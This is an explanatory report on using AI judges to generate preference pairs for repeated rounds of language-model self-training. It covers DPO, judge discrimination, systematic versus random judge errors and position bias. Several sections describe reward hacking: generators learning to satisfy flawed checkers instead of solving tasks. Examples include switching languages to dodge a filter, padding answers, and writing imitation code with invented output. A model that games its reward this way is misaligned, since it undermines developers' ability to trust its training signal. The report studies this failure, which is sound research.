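# When AI-generated comparisons stay a reliable training signal over repeated rounds of self-training

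## The training loop and what counts as a reliable comparison

Training on AI-generated comparisons is a way of improving a language model (a program that writes text one small fragment, or token, at a time) without asking people to grade its answers. The model writes several answers to a request, another program, usually also a language model, picks out the better ones, and a training step makes answers like those more likely. Because no human is involved in these steps, developers can repeat the cycle as often as their computing budget allows. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators make the comparisons. Using annotators is slower and more expensive, but it provides an independent view of which answer is better, which developers lose when an AI makes the comparisons. The model's answers change with each round of training, so the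 loop keeps improving the model only while the AI's comparisons continue to favour better answers.

In this report, the generator is the model being trained, in its role of writing answers (many papers call it the policy). The judge is the AI model whose scores or comparisons provide the training signal. A round is one full cycle of writing answers, judging them and updating the generator. True quality is whatever the developers want the training to improve, such as correctness in mathematics or the preference a person would hold after some thought.

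### One round on one prompt

Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The generator writes four answers, which differ because it picks each token at random according to computed probabilities. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the judge then reads each answer alone and awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores vary between readings, so the judge scores every answer three times and the software averages the results. Say the averages are 4.33, 3.67, 3.67 and 2.00. The top and bottom answers become a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The middle two go unused, and if all four scores are equal, the prompt produces no pair. Yuan and colleagues collected 3,964 such pairs for one update and 6,942 for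 the next. Each update changes the generator slightly, and the updated model writes the answers for the following round.

A judge of this kind is a language model prompted with a grading instruction, the question and the answer. The wording of the instruction greatly affects how often the judge agrees with human raters. With the five-point prompt just described, one fine-tuned Llama 2 model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as human raters had. With a different five-point prompt, the same model's agreement was 26.6%, which is worse than chance, presumably because tied scores count as misses. Some researchers skip the written verdict and read the model's probabilities. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed the judge two answers and compared the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2", which yields a graded preference such as 0.6 against 0.4. They ran every pair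 twice with the order swapped and averaged the results, because judges, especially smaller ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position.

### Comparing two answers, or scoring each one

The judge in the carpet example scores answers one at a time, and the software turns the scores into a comparison. Asking the judge directly which of two answers is better often gives a different result. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *TrustJudge* with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, and found that they conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. That figure includes reversals and cases where only one method gives a tie. They attribute much of the conflict to the coarse scale, on which two answers of visibly different quality can both receive a 4. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, reduced the conflicts to 14.89%.

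Direct comparison can produce inconsistent verdicts. In 15.22% of the small groups of answers that Wang and colleagues tested, the verdicts did not fit any ranking: either A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, or A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. The number of readings also grows faster with comparison than with scoring. Four answers make six pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes twelve readings, the same as scoring each answer three times. With sixteen answers, comparing every pair takes 240 readings, while scoring each answer three times takes 48.

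Nobody has settled whether direct comparisons or absolute scores are safer for training. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that when a generator adds features that please the judge without improving the answer, direct comparisons flip in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in only 9%. This is a concern for a training loop, because training pushes the generator towards whatever wins. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) collects earlier findings that comparisons agree better with humans, though they are more biased towards length and tone, and that absolute scores are more vulnerable to answers written to fool the judge.

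### What the update does

The commonest way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older goal in RLHF. That goal was to make the average reward as high as possible while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before the update:

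$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The number β sets the price of movement. The best solution takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Turned around, that relation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels when two answers to the same prompt meet. One more assumption finishes the derivation. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, holds that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The result is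 a loss, a quantity that training drives down:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The preferred answer is y_w (for winner) and the rejected answer is y_l (for loser). For any answer y, ρ(y) is the ratio of π_θ(y | x), the probability that the model in training gives the whole answer, to π_ref(y | x), the probability that the reference model gives it. The θ stands for the weights of the model in training. The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

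At the start the two models are identical, so ρ equals 1 for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, then with β = 0.1, the value in the carpet recipe, the loss falls only to 0.626. For σ to reach 0.9, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by a factor of more than three billion, which is less than 4% per token when spread over two answers of 300 tokens each. With a larger β, σ reaches the same value after a smaller shift in the odds. DPO uses this to limit the model's movement without a separate penalty term.

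The DPO loss doesn't include true quality, so if the judge labels a pair the wrong way round, the update raises the likelihood of the worse answer just as it would for a better one. The update can even be larger when the label is wrong, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders against the label. The loss also leaves out the size of the judge's preference, so a pair scored 4.33 and 4.00 counts the same as one scored 4.33 and 2.00. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, no consistent set of rewards can produce them, and the Bradley–Terry assumption fails.

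The KL limit has a second purpose, which matters more for repeated training. Rafailov and colleagues note that it keeps the generator near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. This protection weakens over several rounds. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the repeated update with a penalty on distance from the latest model, not the original one, so each round can move the generator further from the original.

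Many recent loops use reinforcement learning instead of DPO, with the judge's output as the reward. The generator writes a group of answers, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each round is then a single training step, but it depends on the judge in the same way.

### Three arrangements of generator and judge

The judge may be a separate model that stays fixed throughout. Lee and colleagues mostly used this setup, training Google's smallest PaLM 2 model on the preferences of the largest.

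The judge may instead be a frozen copy of the generator. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a copy saved before training to compare answers in pairs, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

The judge can also change together with the generator. Yuan and colleagues use a single model for both roles, so every update affects both. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate judge and retrains it each round on the latest answers. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, is an in-between case. It uses a copy of the generator as judge and refreshes it only periodically.

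A fixed judge or a frozen copy treats a given pair the same way in round ten as in round one, so any loss of accuracy comes from the new answers. If the judge changes too, its standards may also have changed. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) makes this distinction for image generators. A generator can exploit a fixed judge, or training can change the judge through the parameters the two share. Judge drift means any change over rounds in how well the judge tracks true quality, so it covers both cases.

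### From Constitutional AI to judges that change

Early systems are now outdated, but they had most parts of the training loop. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Their generator wrote two responses to a provocative prompt, and a separate model chose between them under a written principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human ones about helpfulness, trained a preference model (a model that scores answers) on the mixture, and then ran reinforcement learning with its score as the reward. The AI made its comparisons only once, before reinforcement learning began. As future work, Bai and colleagues proposed updating the preference model with new AI feedback so that it would keep up with the generator's output.

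A year later, Lee and colleagues asked whether AI labels could replace human ones, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer with an AI's. On summaries, human raters preferred the AI-feedback model to the untreated baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback model to the same baseline 73% of the time. When raters compared the two models directly, they preferred each equally often. In later rounds, a reward model trained on the first generator's answers becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale" because the generator has changed. They could retrain the reward model periodically, which takes time, or drop it and have the judge score each new answer directly from 1 to 10. They tried direct scoring, in one case using the same checkpoint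 as both judge and initial generator, and human raters preferred the result to the baseline 66% of the time. Direct scoring removes the stale reward model but doesn't guarantee that the judge scores new answers as well as it scored the old ones.

The next methods used judges that also change, as in Yuan and colleagues (2024) and, more recently, *J-Zero*. Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge sets a ceiling, because once the generator has learned every distinction the judge can make, further comparisons teach it nothing. This argument is sound but incomplete, because a judge that can improve can also get worse. The original approach also remains in use. According to Anthropic, Claude now uses the company's constitution, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution*, to construct training data that includes rankings of possible responses.

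### Reliability belongs to a round

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it orders correctly, with respect to a stated distribution of pairs. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on which distribution is used. For training, the relevant distribution is the one the current generator produces on the training prompts. So a judge is reliable in round t if, given two answers of unequal quality from that round's generator, it picks the better one clearly more often than not.

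Even this is a little generous, because a recipe that keeps only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers trains on a small, selected set of pairs. An answer can get the top score because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

A test set fixed in advance measures how well the judge ranks a fixed set of answers, which may differ from those the generator now produces. Yuan and colleagues checked their judge against human rankings of existing answers and found that agreement rose from 78.7% to 80.4% to 81.7% over successive models. The judge did improve on those answers. But over the same period, the average length of the generator's own answers more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, and the test set could not measure how the judge handled the longer ones.

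In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the same limit with trained reward models. Scores on their benchmark predicted very well how useful a reward model would be for picking the best of 16 finished answers (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models). But when reward models were used for training, a higher score made almost no difference once the reward model was decent, and top-scoring reward models built from a different base model than the generator often failed to improve it. They conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

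A judge can become less reliable without changing. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers that contain an arithmetic slip, but 80% of those that misread the problem in fluent prose. When slips make up 90% of the generator's wrong answers, the judge accepts 17% of wrong answers overall. Training removes the slips because the judge catches them, but the fluent misreadings survive. Once misreadings make up 80% of the remaining errors, the same judge accepts 66%. This happens with real judges too. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports that a fixed judge's acceptance of wrong answers to school mathematics problems rose from 26.5% to 86% as a small generator trained against it without a KL penalty.

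Such numbers exist because school mathematics has an answer key. For carpet stains or essays, the equivalent check needs fresh human labels on the current generator's answers each time it is run, and few projects pay for them. A cheaper substitute is a second AI. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on software agents that judge their own work, compares the generator's verdicts with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5, on 200 pairs every ten training steps. Agreement (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) stays around 0.6 to 0.7 and slips somewhat later in training. Every ten steps is the right schedule for a check, but this one measures only whether the two models agree, and both could be wrong.

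### Three separate questions

It helps to keep apart three things that a single rising benchmark curve runs together: whether the judge favours better answers now, whether the update turns those verdicts into better answers, and whether the judge still favours better answers afterwards. Song and colleagues supply the bookkeeping for a single round. Write Q_t for the average true quality of the generator's answers in round t. Then

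$$Q_{t+1} - Q_t \;\ge\; \text{gap}_t - \varepsilon_t$$

The generation-verification gap is the gain in true quality from filtering or reweighting the current answers by the judge's verdicts, before any training. The error ε_t bounds how far the updated model's quality can differ from that of the filtered answers. Filtering or reweighting can help only if the answers vary in quality. If the generator always wrote its single most likely answer, all four answers would be identical and no judge could help.

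Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the generator is likely to write. In their experiments, a less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores sometimes worked better. The proof concerns training on scores, so it does not carry over directly to DPO, which uses which answer scored higher but not by how much.

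Whether the judge still favours better answers afterwards arises only because the loop repeats. Adding the inequality up over T rounds gives

$$Q_T - Q_0 \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(\text{gap}_t - \varepsilon_t\right)$$

and every gap in that sum belongs to a different generator, and in some loops to a different judge. Measuring the judge before training starts fixes the first gap and none of the others.

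## When one round of comparisons improves the model

Song and colleagues define the gap in a way that fits most training methods. Each answer to a prompt gets a weight that depends on the judge's verdict. A filter gives accepted answers a weight of one and rejected answers a weight of zero. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the weight exp(score/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives a new distribution of answers. The gap is the average true quality of the new distribution minus that of the old one.

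A little algebra shows what it depends on. Write u(y) for an answer's true quality and let all averages run over the generator's original answers. On a single prompt,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Weights are never negative, so the gap has the same sign as the covariance. The overall gap is therefore positive if the judge's weights correlate positively with true quality on every prompt, which is the sufficient condition Song and colleagues state. By their inequality, the round is guaranteed to improve the model if the gap also exceeds the training error ε. A positive correlation on every prompt isn't necessary, because large gains on most prompts can outweigh losses on a few. Developers can even use a negative correlation if they detect it with a small set of labelled answers and reverse the weights.

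For answers that are simply right or wrong, two rates describe the judge. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The first minus the second is the judge's discrimination, D, which statisticians call Youden's index. At D = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness. If a fraction a of the generator's answers are correct, the gap from filtering is

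$$\text{gap} = \frac{a(1-a)\,D}{\text{share of answers accepted}}$$

Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so D is 0.3. The judge accepts 66% of all answers, and 27% of those are correct, which is a gap of about 7 points over the generator's 20%. If the generator is right 99% of the time, the same judge produces a gap of only a third of a point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the difference between the generator's current quality and the best possible quality.

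### What one round of filtering gains

Song and colleagues measured gaps on 21 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then judged its own answers. The researchers preferred the gap to the simpler measure of comparing a model's scores before and after training. When they trained four of the models, the accuracy of two rose by more than the gap, because those two had also learned to put their answers in the format the marking script expected.

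The smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, solved 11% of the problems, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed that by between −3.7 and +0.4 points, depending on how it gave the verdicts. Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and they name Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as further examples, though the results for those two are less clear. When the judge wrote a short justification before its verdict, both models gained less than one point. Ranking answers by the probability the judge gave to the word "Correct" instead produced gains of up to 4.6 and 2.3 points, respectively, but with a different cut-off Qwen-2 0.5B lost 6.6 points. The probability method also failed on some larger models, lowering Qwen-1.5 14B's score by up to 5.6 points. Written justifications led to gains for every medium-sized and large model.

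With written scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. In the Qwen-1.5 family, it went from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, with a dip in between. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because larger models make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot. The trend in the relative gap also disappeared in the Qwen-1.5 chat models, which makes it a weaker guide for practice, since many training loops start from models that already follow instructions.

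Song and colleagues then tested combinations of judges and generators from the same family. The gap grew when they used a stronger judge with the same generator and shrank when they used a stronger generator with the same judge. A weak judge paired with a strong generator sometimes produced no gain, so a judge that helped one generator may not help a stronger one.

The gain from filtering depends on the task as much as on the model's size. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, but filtering by its own verdicts added less than a third of a percentage point, and no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point. A model that lacks a fact, such as who won a particular election, can't tell which of its guesses is right either. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, filtering helps only if the model can do the checking. A finished Sudoku grid is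 far easier to check than to fill in, but on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained much. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering raised that to 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked Sudoku grids.

All these tasks have answer keys, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the model sizes at which gaps appeared mean little for current systems.

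### The threshold at zero discrimination

A positive gap shows that filtering would help, but not how fast training moves or where it ends. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for reinforcement learning on groups of answers, with a judge that makes mistakes at constant rates. Take one prompt, and let p be the probability that the generator writes a wrong answer. The judge accepts a share q of all answers, where

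$$q = \text{TPR} - D\,p$$

and TPR is the true-positive rate. An accepted answer earns a reward of one and a rejected answer earns zero. Training subtracts the group's average reward, q, and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). After that step a correct answer scores Dp/σ on average and a wrong one scores −D(1 − p)/σ. The difference between them is D/σ.

The update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to this difference times p(1 − p), because the model has something to compare only when it writes both correct and wrong answers. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in p(1 − p) a second time. With η for the learning rate, the result is

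$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{D}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right side of the equation except D is positive, so wrong answers die out if D is positive and take over if it is negative. If D is zero, the model drifts. Halving the size of D roughly doubles the training time. A perfect judge would reduce wrong answers about four times as fast as the judge in the example above, where p = 0.8 and D = 0.3. Under this equation, a generator that never answers a prompt correctly will not start to, however good the judge is.

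Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked every program with unit tests and then flipped the result at random, at fixed rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

| D | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
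|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The sign change occurs where the theory predicts, but the near-total collapse at −0.1 looks too large compared with the modest gain at +0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because programs that ran past the length limit automatically scored zero, which may have pushed the effective D down further as the model got worse. The two rows at 0.3 also differ, which suggests that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

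Rad and colleagues claim that noise changes how fast a model learns, but that any positive D eventually leads to the same accuracy. They acknowledge that their experiment was too short to show this, and in their theory it holds only for training without a KL penalty. With a penalty that ties the generator to a fixed reference model, the share of wrong answers settles above zero, and it settles higher when D is smaller.

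Other experiments with random flips mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty judges and automatic checkers. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on competition mathematics with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped (D = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips (D = 0.4), where the theory predicts only slower learning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of clean training on programming problems at noise rates of up to 20%, when the noise affected whole groups of answers together. Gupta and Joshi note that flipping 10% of individual results lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

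Judges of checkable answers can have a D well above the threshold. Gupta and Joshi list a reward model for mathematics that accepts 2.0% of wrong answers and rejects 39.2% of correct ones, so its D is about 0.59. Repeated self-training with that judge would be slow but safe if average discrimination were all that mattered.

### A good average can hide bad prompts

The equation applies to each prompt separately. If D is 0.5 on nine prompts and −0.5 on the tenth, the average is 0.4, but training still makes wrong answers more common on the tenth prompt. Song and colleagues' sufficient condition must hold "on every prompt" for the same reason.

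Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied real errors with this uneven pattern. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, comes with about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. Those programs pass every time, so the error doesn't average out as random flips do. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B twice on the same 250 tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with roughly a hundred replacement tests per task. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and found 77 tasks where the original tests let wrong programs through. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs that earned a reward during training failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the clean tasks.

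Averaged over all tasks, the original tests still separated good programs from bad ones, so D was positive and the overall damage was small. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger set, while performance on unseen tasks was only 0.20 points lower. Zhang's upper bound on that loss is 0.75 points.

This is partly because of how the training method compares answers. When a correct and a wrong program both pass, they earn the same reward, so the update favours neither. Training pushes towards wrong programs only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% to 14% of the groups where anything passed. The untrained model had already been writing these wrong programs. Only 47.6% of the false passes were code with real bugs, and many of the others came from faults in the larger test set.

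Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model families and found the same concentration of errors. The share of rewarded programs that were false passes didn't grow in any of them, even in runs of 800 steps. This is only partly reassuring, because the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a generator better at finding loopholes might behave differently. A test suite is also much simpler than a language model judge, whose verdict can change with an answer's tone or layout.

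### From accept and reject to preference pairs

Many loops train on pairs, and discrimination carries over to them directly. Put a correct answer next to a wrong one and let the judge rule on each independently. Write T for the true-positive rate and F for the false-positive rate. The judge accepts only the correct answer with probability T(1 − F) and only the wrong one with probability (1 − T)F. In all other cases the two verdicts are the same and a coin toss decides. The correct answer therefore wins with probability

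$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[T(1-F) - (1-T)F\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{D}{2}$$

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.6, that is 65%. At the threshold, D = 0, the judge does no better than a coin flip.

In practice developers rarely keep the coin tosses. They pair an answer that the judge accepted with one that it rejected, and what such pairs contain depends heavily on how good the generator is. For the judge in the example:

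| Preferred answer over rejected answer | Generator 20% correct | Generator 80% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over wrong | 26% | 43% |
| Wrong over correct | 4% | 7% |
| Wrong over wrong | 68% | 7% |
| Correct over correct | 2% | 43% |

In both columns, when a pair has one correct and one wrong answer, the judge prefers the correct one six times as often as the wrong one. Testing the judge only on such pairs would therefore give an accuracy of 86%. But with the weaker generator, they make up just 30% of the training data, and in 68% of pairs both answers are wrong.

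When both answers in a pair are wrong, the generator learns whatever distinguishes the wrong answers the judge accepts from those it rejects, rather than directly learning to favour correct answers over wrong ones. Such pairs are useful if the judge tends to accept near misses. If its mistakes are random, there is no consistent difference to learn, and the updates roughly cancel over many pairs. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models only on pairs of wrong answers ranked by language models. The language models could rank degrees of wrongness up to 20.9% better than chance, and training on their rankings produced answers that were less wrong and sometimes correct. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) similarly reports that a model can learn from the difference between two weak answers even when neither is good. It adds that some differences teach nothing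 useful, and that nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which ones will help.

In the bad case, the judge accepts wrong answers because they are fluent or confident. The 68% then consistently train the model to write fluent wrong answers, and they outnumber the correct-over-wrong pairs by more than two to one. T and F are the same in all three cases, so a developer can't use these two rates to tell which case applies.

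Suppose a judge picks the correct answer over a wrong one 65% of the time, independently in each comparison. A tournament that pairs off answers and keeps the winners would raise accuracy from 20% to 24.8% in the first round, then to 30.4% and 36.7%, with a slightly larger gain each time. Song and colleagues ran such tournaments and found that the gain generally fell from round to round. Gains must shrink once most of the answers are correct, which explains some of the decline, but the total gains were also small. Keeping one answer in 32 raised Qwen-1.5 7B's accuracy by only 3.6 points from 53%, less than a single round would have added under the 65% assumption. Song and colleagues attribute the falling gains to the surviving answers, which increasingly include wrong ones that the judge can't recognize as wrong, so the judge's errors can't have been independent.

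### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define the distinction exactly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A judge's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if the probability also depends on the question or on something else about the answer, for example when a judge passes every answer that contains a certain word. The generator can learn to use that word, whereas random errors have no such feature for it to learn. The equation that Rad and colleagues derived assumes that errors are random within each prompt.

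Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by adding each to a perfect checker and using it to train small models to add and subtract decimals. The models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the unaltered checker. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, even when the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated words until the language detector no longer identified them as English.

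Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the models learned to produce near misses and improved no further. With a checker that passed anything containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising before it reached its normal level. When the required word was "python" instead, training collapsed because the models began writing imitation code and inventing its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The outcome depended on how often the rewarded behavior occurred at the start and on whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

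The checker's error rate at the start was a poor guide to these results. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true answer. The checker made fewer mistakes, but training went worse because every remaining mistake pushed the models in the same direction. Neither the initial error rate nor D could have predicted this. The false-positive rate rose towards one as the models learned which wrong answers the checker accepted.

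Gupta and Joshi also conclude, across their 58 studies, that the structure of the errors matters more than their frequency. They add an intermediate case, which covers Zhang's leaky tests, where errors are systematic but the generator cannot steer its outputs to produce more of them. The harm is then gradual or limited. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

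In their survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the generator worse, while judges at 92% or more improved it. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple threshold. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means D = 0.62. If that figure had held during training and the errors had been random, those judges should have slowly improved the generator. Either their errors were systematic, or they did much worse on the generator's answers than on the test set.

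### Order effects and cycles

Judges differ widely in how much an answer's position sways them. *BayesJudge* (2026) collected pairs of summaries on which swapping the order changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second position, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little bias. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. So the same judge can lean in opposite directions on different material, and a correction developed on one task may increase the bias on another. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, notes that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Answers from the same generator often are.

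An order effect can be random or systematic, depending on how the software orders the answers it shows the judge. If the software shuffles them, the generator can't control where its answer appears, and the effect works like random noise. Suppose that 30% of verdicts follow position alone and the rest pick the better answer 80% of the time. The judge then picks the better answer 71% of the time overall, which slows learning but doesn't bias it. If the software always puts the newer model's answer second and the judge favors the second answer, the effect becomes systematic and makes the newer model look more improved than it is.

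Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reduce position bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), where the judge compares edited videos, repeated runs in one order agreed 83% to 87% of the time, yet win rates shifted sharply when the order changed. Running each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels most of the bias but takes twice as many judge calls. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the bias by adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry model, which keeps it out of the fitted quality scores.

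Cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are mostly a symptom of random error. If three answers have a true order and each comparison is right with probability c, independently of the others, a cycle appears with probability c(1 − c). That is 23% for a judge that is right 65% of the time and 25% for one that guesses at random, so the cycle rate barely distinguishes the two. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses cycles to locate random errors and notes that systematic errors don't produce them. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer never creates a cycle. The paper therefore treats a judge's stability and its accuracy as separate properties.

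Some cycles have causes other than random error. A judge that always picks the first answer produces a cycle if it is shown A before B, B before C and C before A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, as expected if random error causes cycles. But letting the judge reason in writing before a direct comparison made it both more accurate and more prone to cycles. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores removed nearly all the cycles. This method doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, which affects the scores just as it affects the comparisons.

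## One model as both generator and judge

When one model both writes the answers and judges them, every update to the generator also changes the judge. Yuan and colleagues proposed this arrangement so that a frozen judge would not limit how much the generator could improve. Judging is a form of instruction following, because the model is instructed to give a score with reasons. Training that makes the model better at following instructions in general might therefore make it a better judge, and the next round would then start from better preference pairs. But an update can also make the model a worse judge, which degrades the preference pairs used for the next update.

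### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The loop needs a model that can already answer requests and grade answers, so they first fine-tuned it on two small datasets from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. One set held 3,200 requests with highly rated answers.

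The other set was used to teach the model grading. It took more work to build because Open Assistant has human rankings of several answers to the same request, but no scores out of five or written reasons. Yuan and colleagues had a model trained only on the first set write a short justification and a score for each answer, and they kept the results whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as the humans had. They also removed some examples with the most common score, because the model gave so many answers a 4. That left 1,630 grading examples for training and 541 for testing.

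Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new requests in the style of the seed data. M1 answered them and graded its answers as in the carpet example, and DPO on the resulting pairs produced M2. M2 then generated the pairs used to train M3, so only two updates used the model's own grades.

A separate judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, also played a small part. During each update, Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and decided when to stop training by having Claude 2 compare each copy's answers to 253 requests with the previous copy's. Claude 2 did not help choose the preference pairs, but it limited how far each round could go wrong, a protection that a fully closed loop would lack.

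The human rankings mattered a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues ran the loop from a model that had never seen the grading examples, it often failed to write a score in the required format, and the scores it did write were mostly 4. Tied answers can't form a preference pair. The same number of requests therefore yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, 14% and 6% of the numbers with grading data. This model also improved, but it fell further behind the main version with each round.

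A simpler kind of self-training, in which the model imitates its own best answers without any rejected ones, did not help. With 11,254 answers that had a perfect score of 5 added to its fine-tuning data, the model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Any useful information in the judge's scores therefore seems to have been in the contrast between answers to the same request.

### Three models and a fixed test set

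| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.27% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.29% |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.70% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 everyday requests on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. At the time, M3 ranked ahead of Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4. These models are long obsolete, and the result matters now mainly because so many later self-training loops are based on the design.

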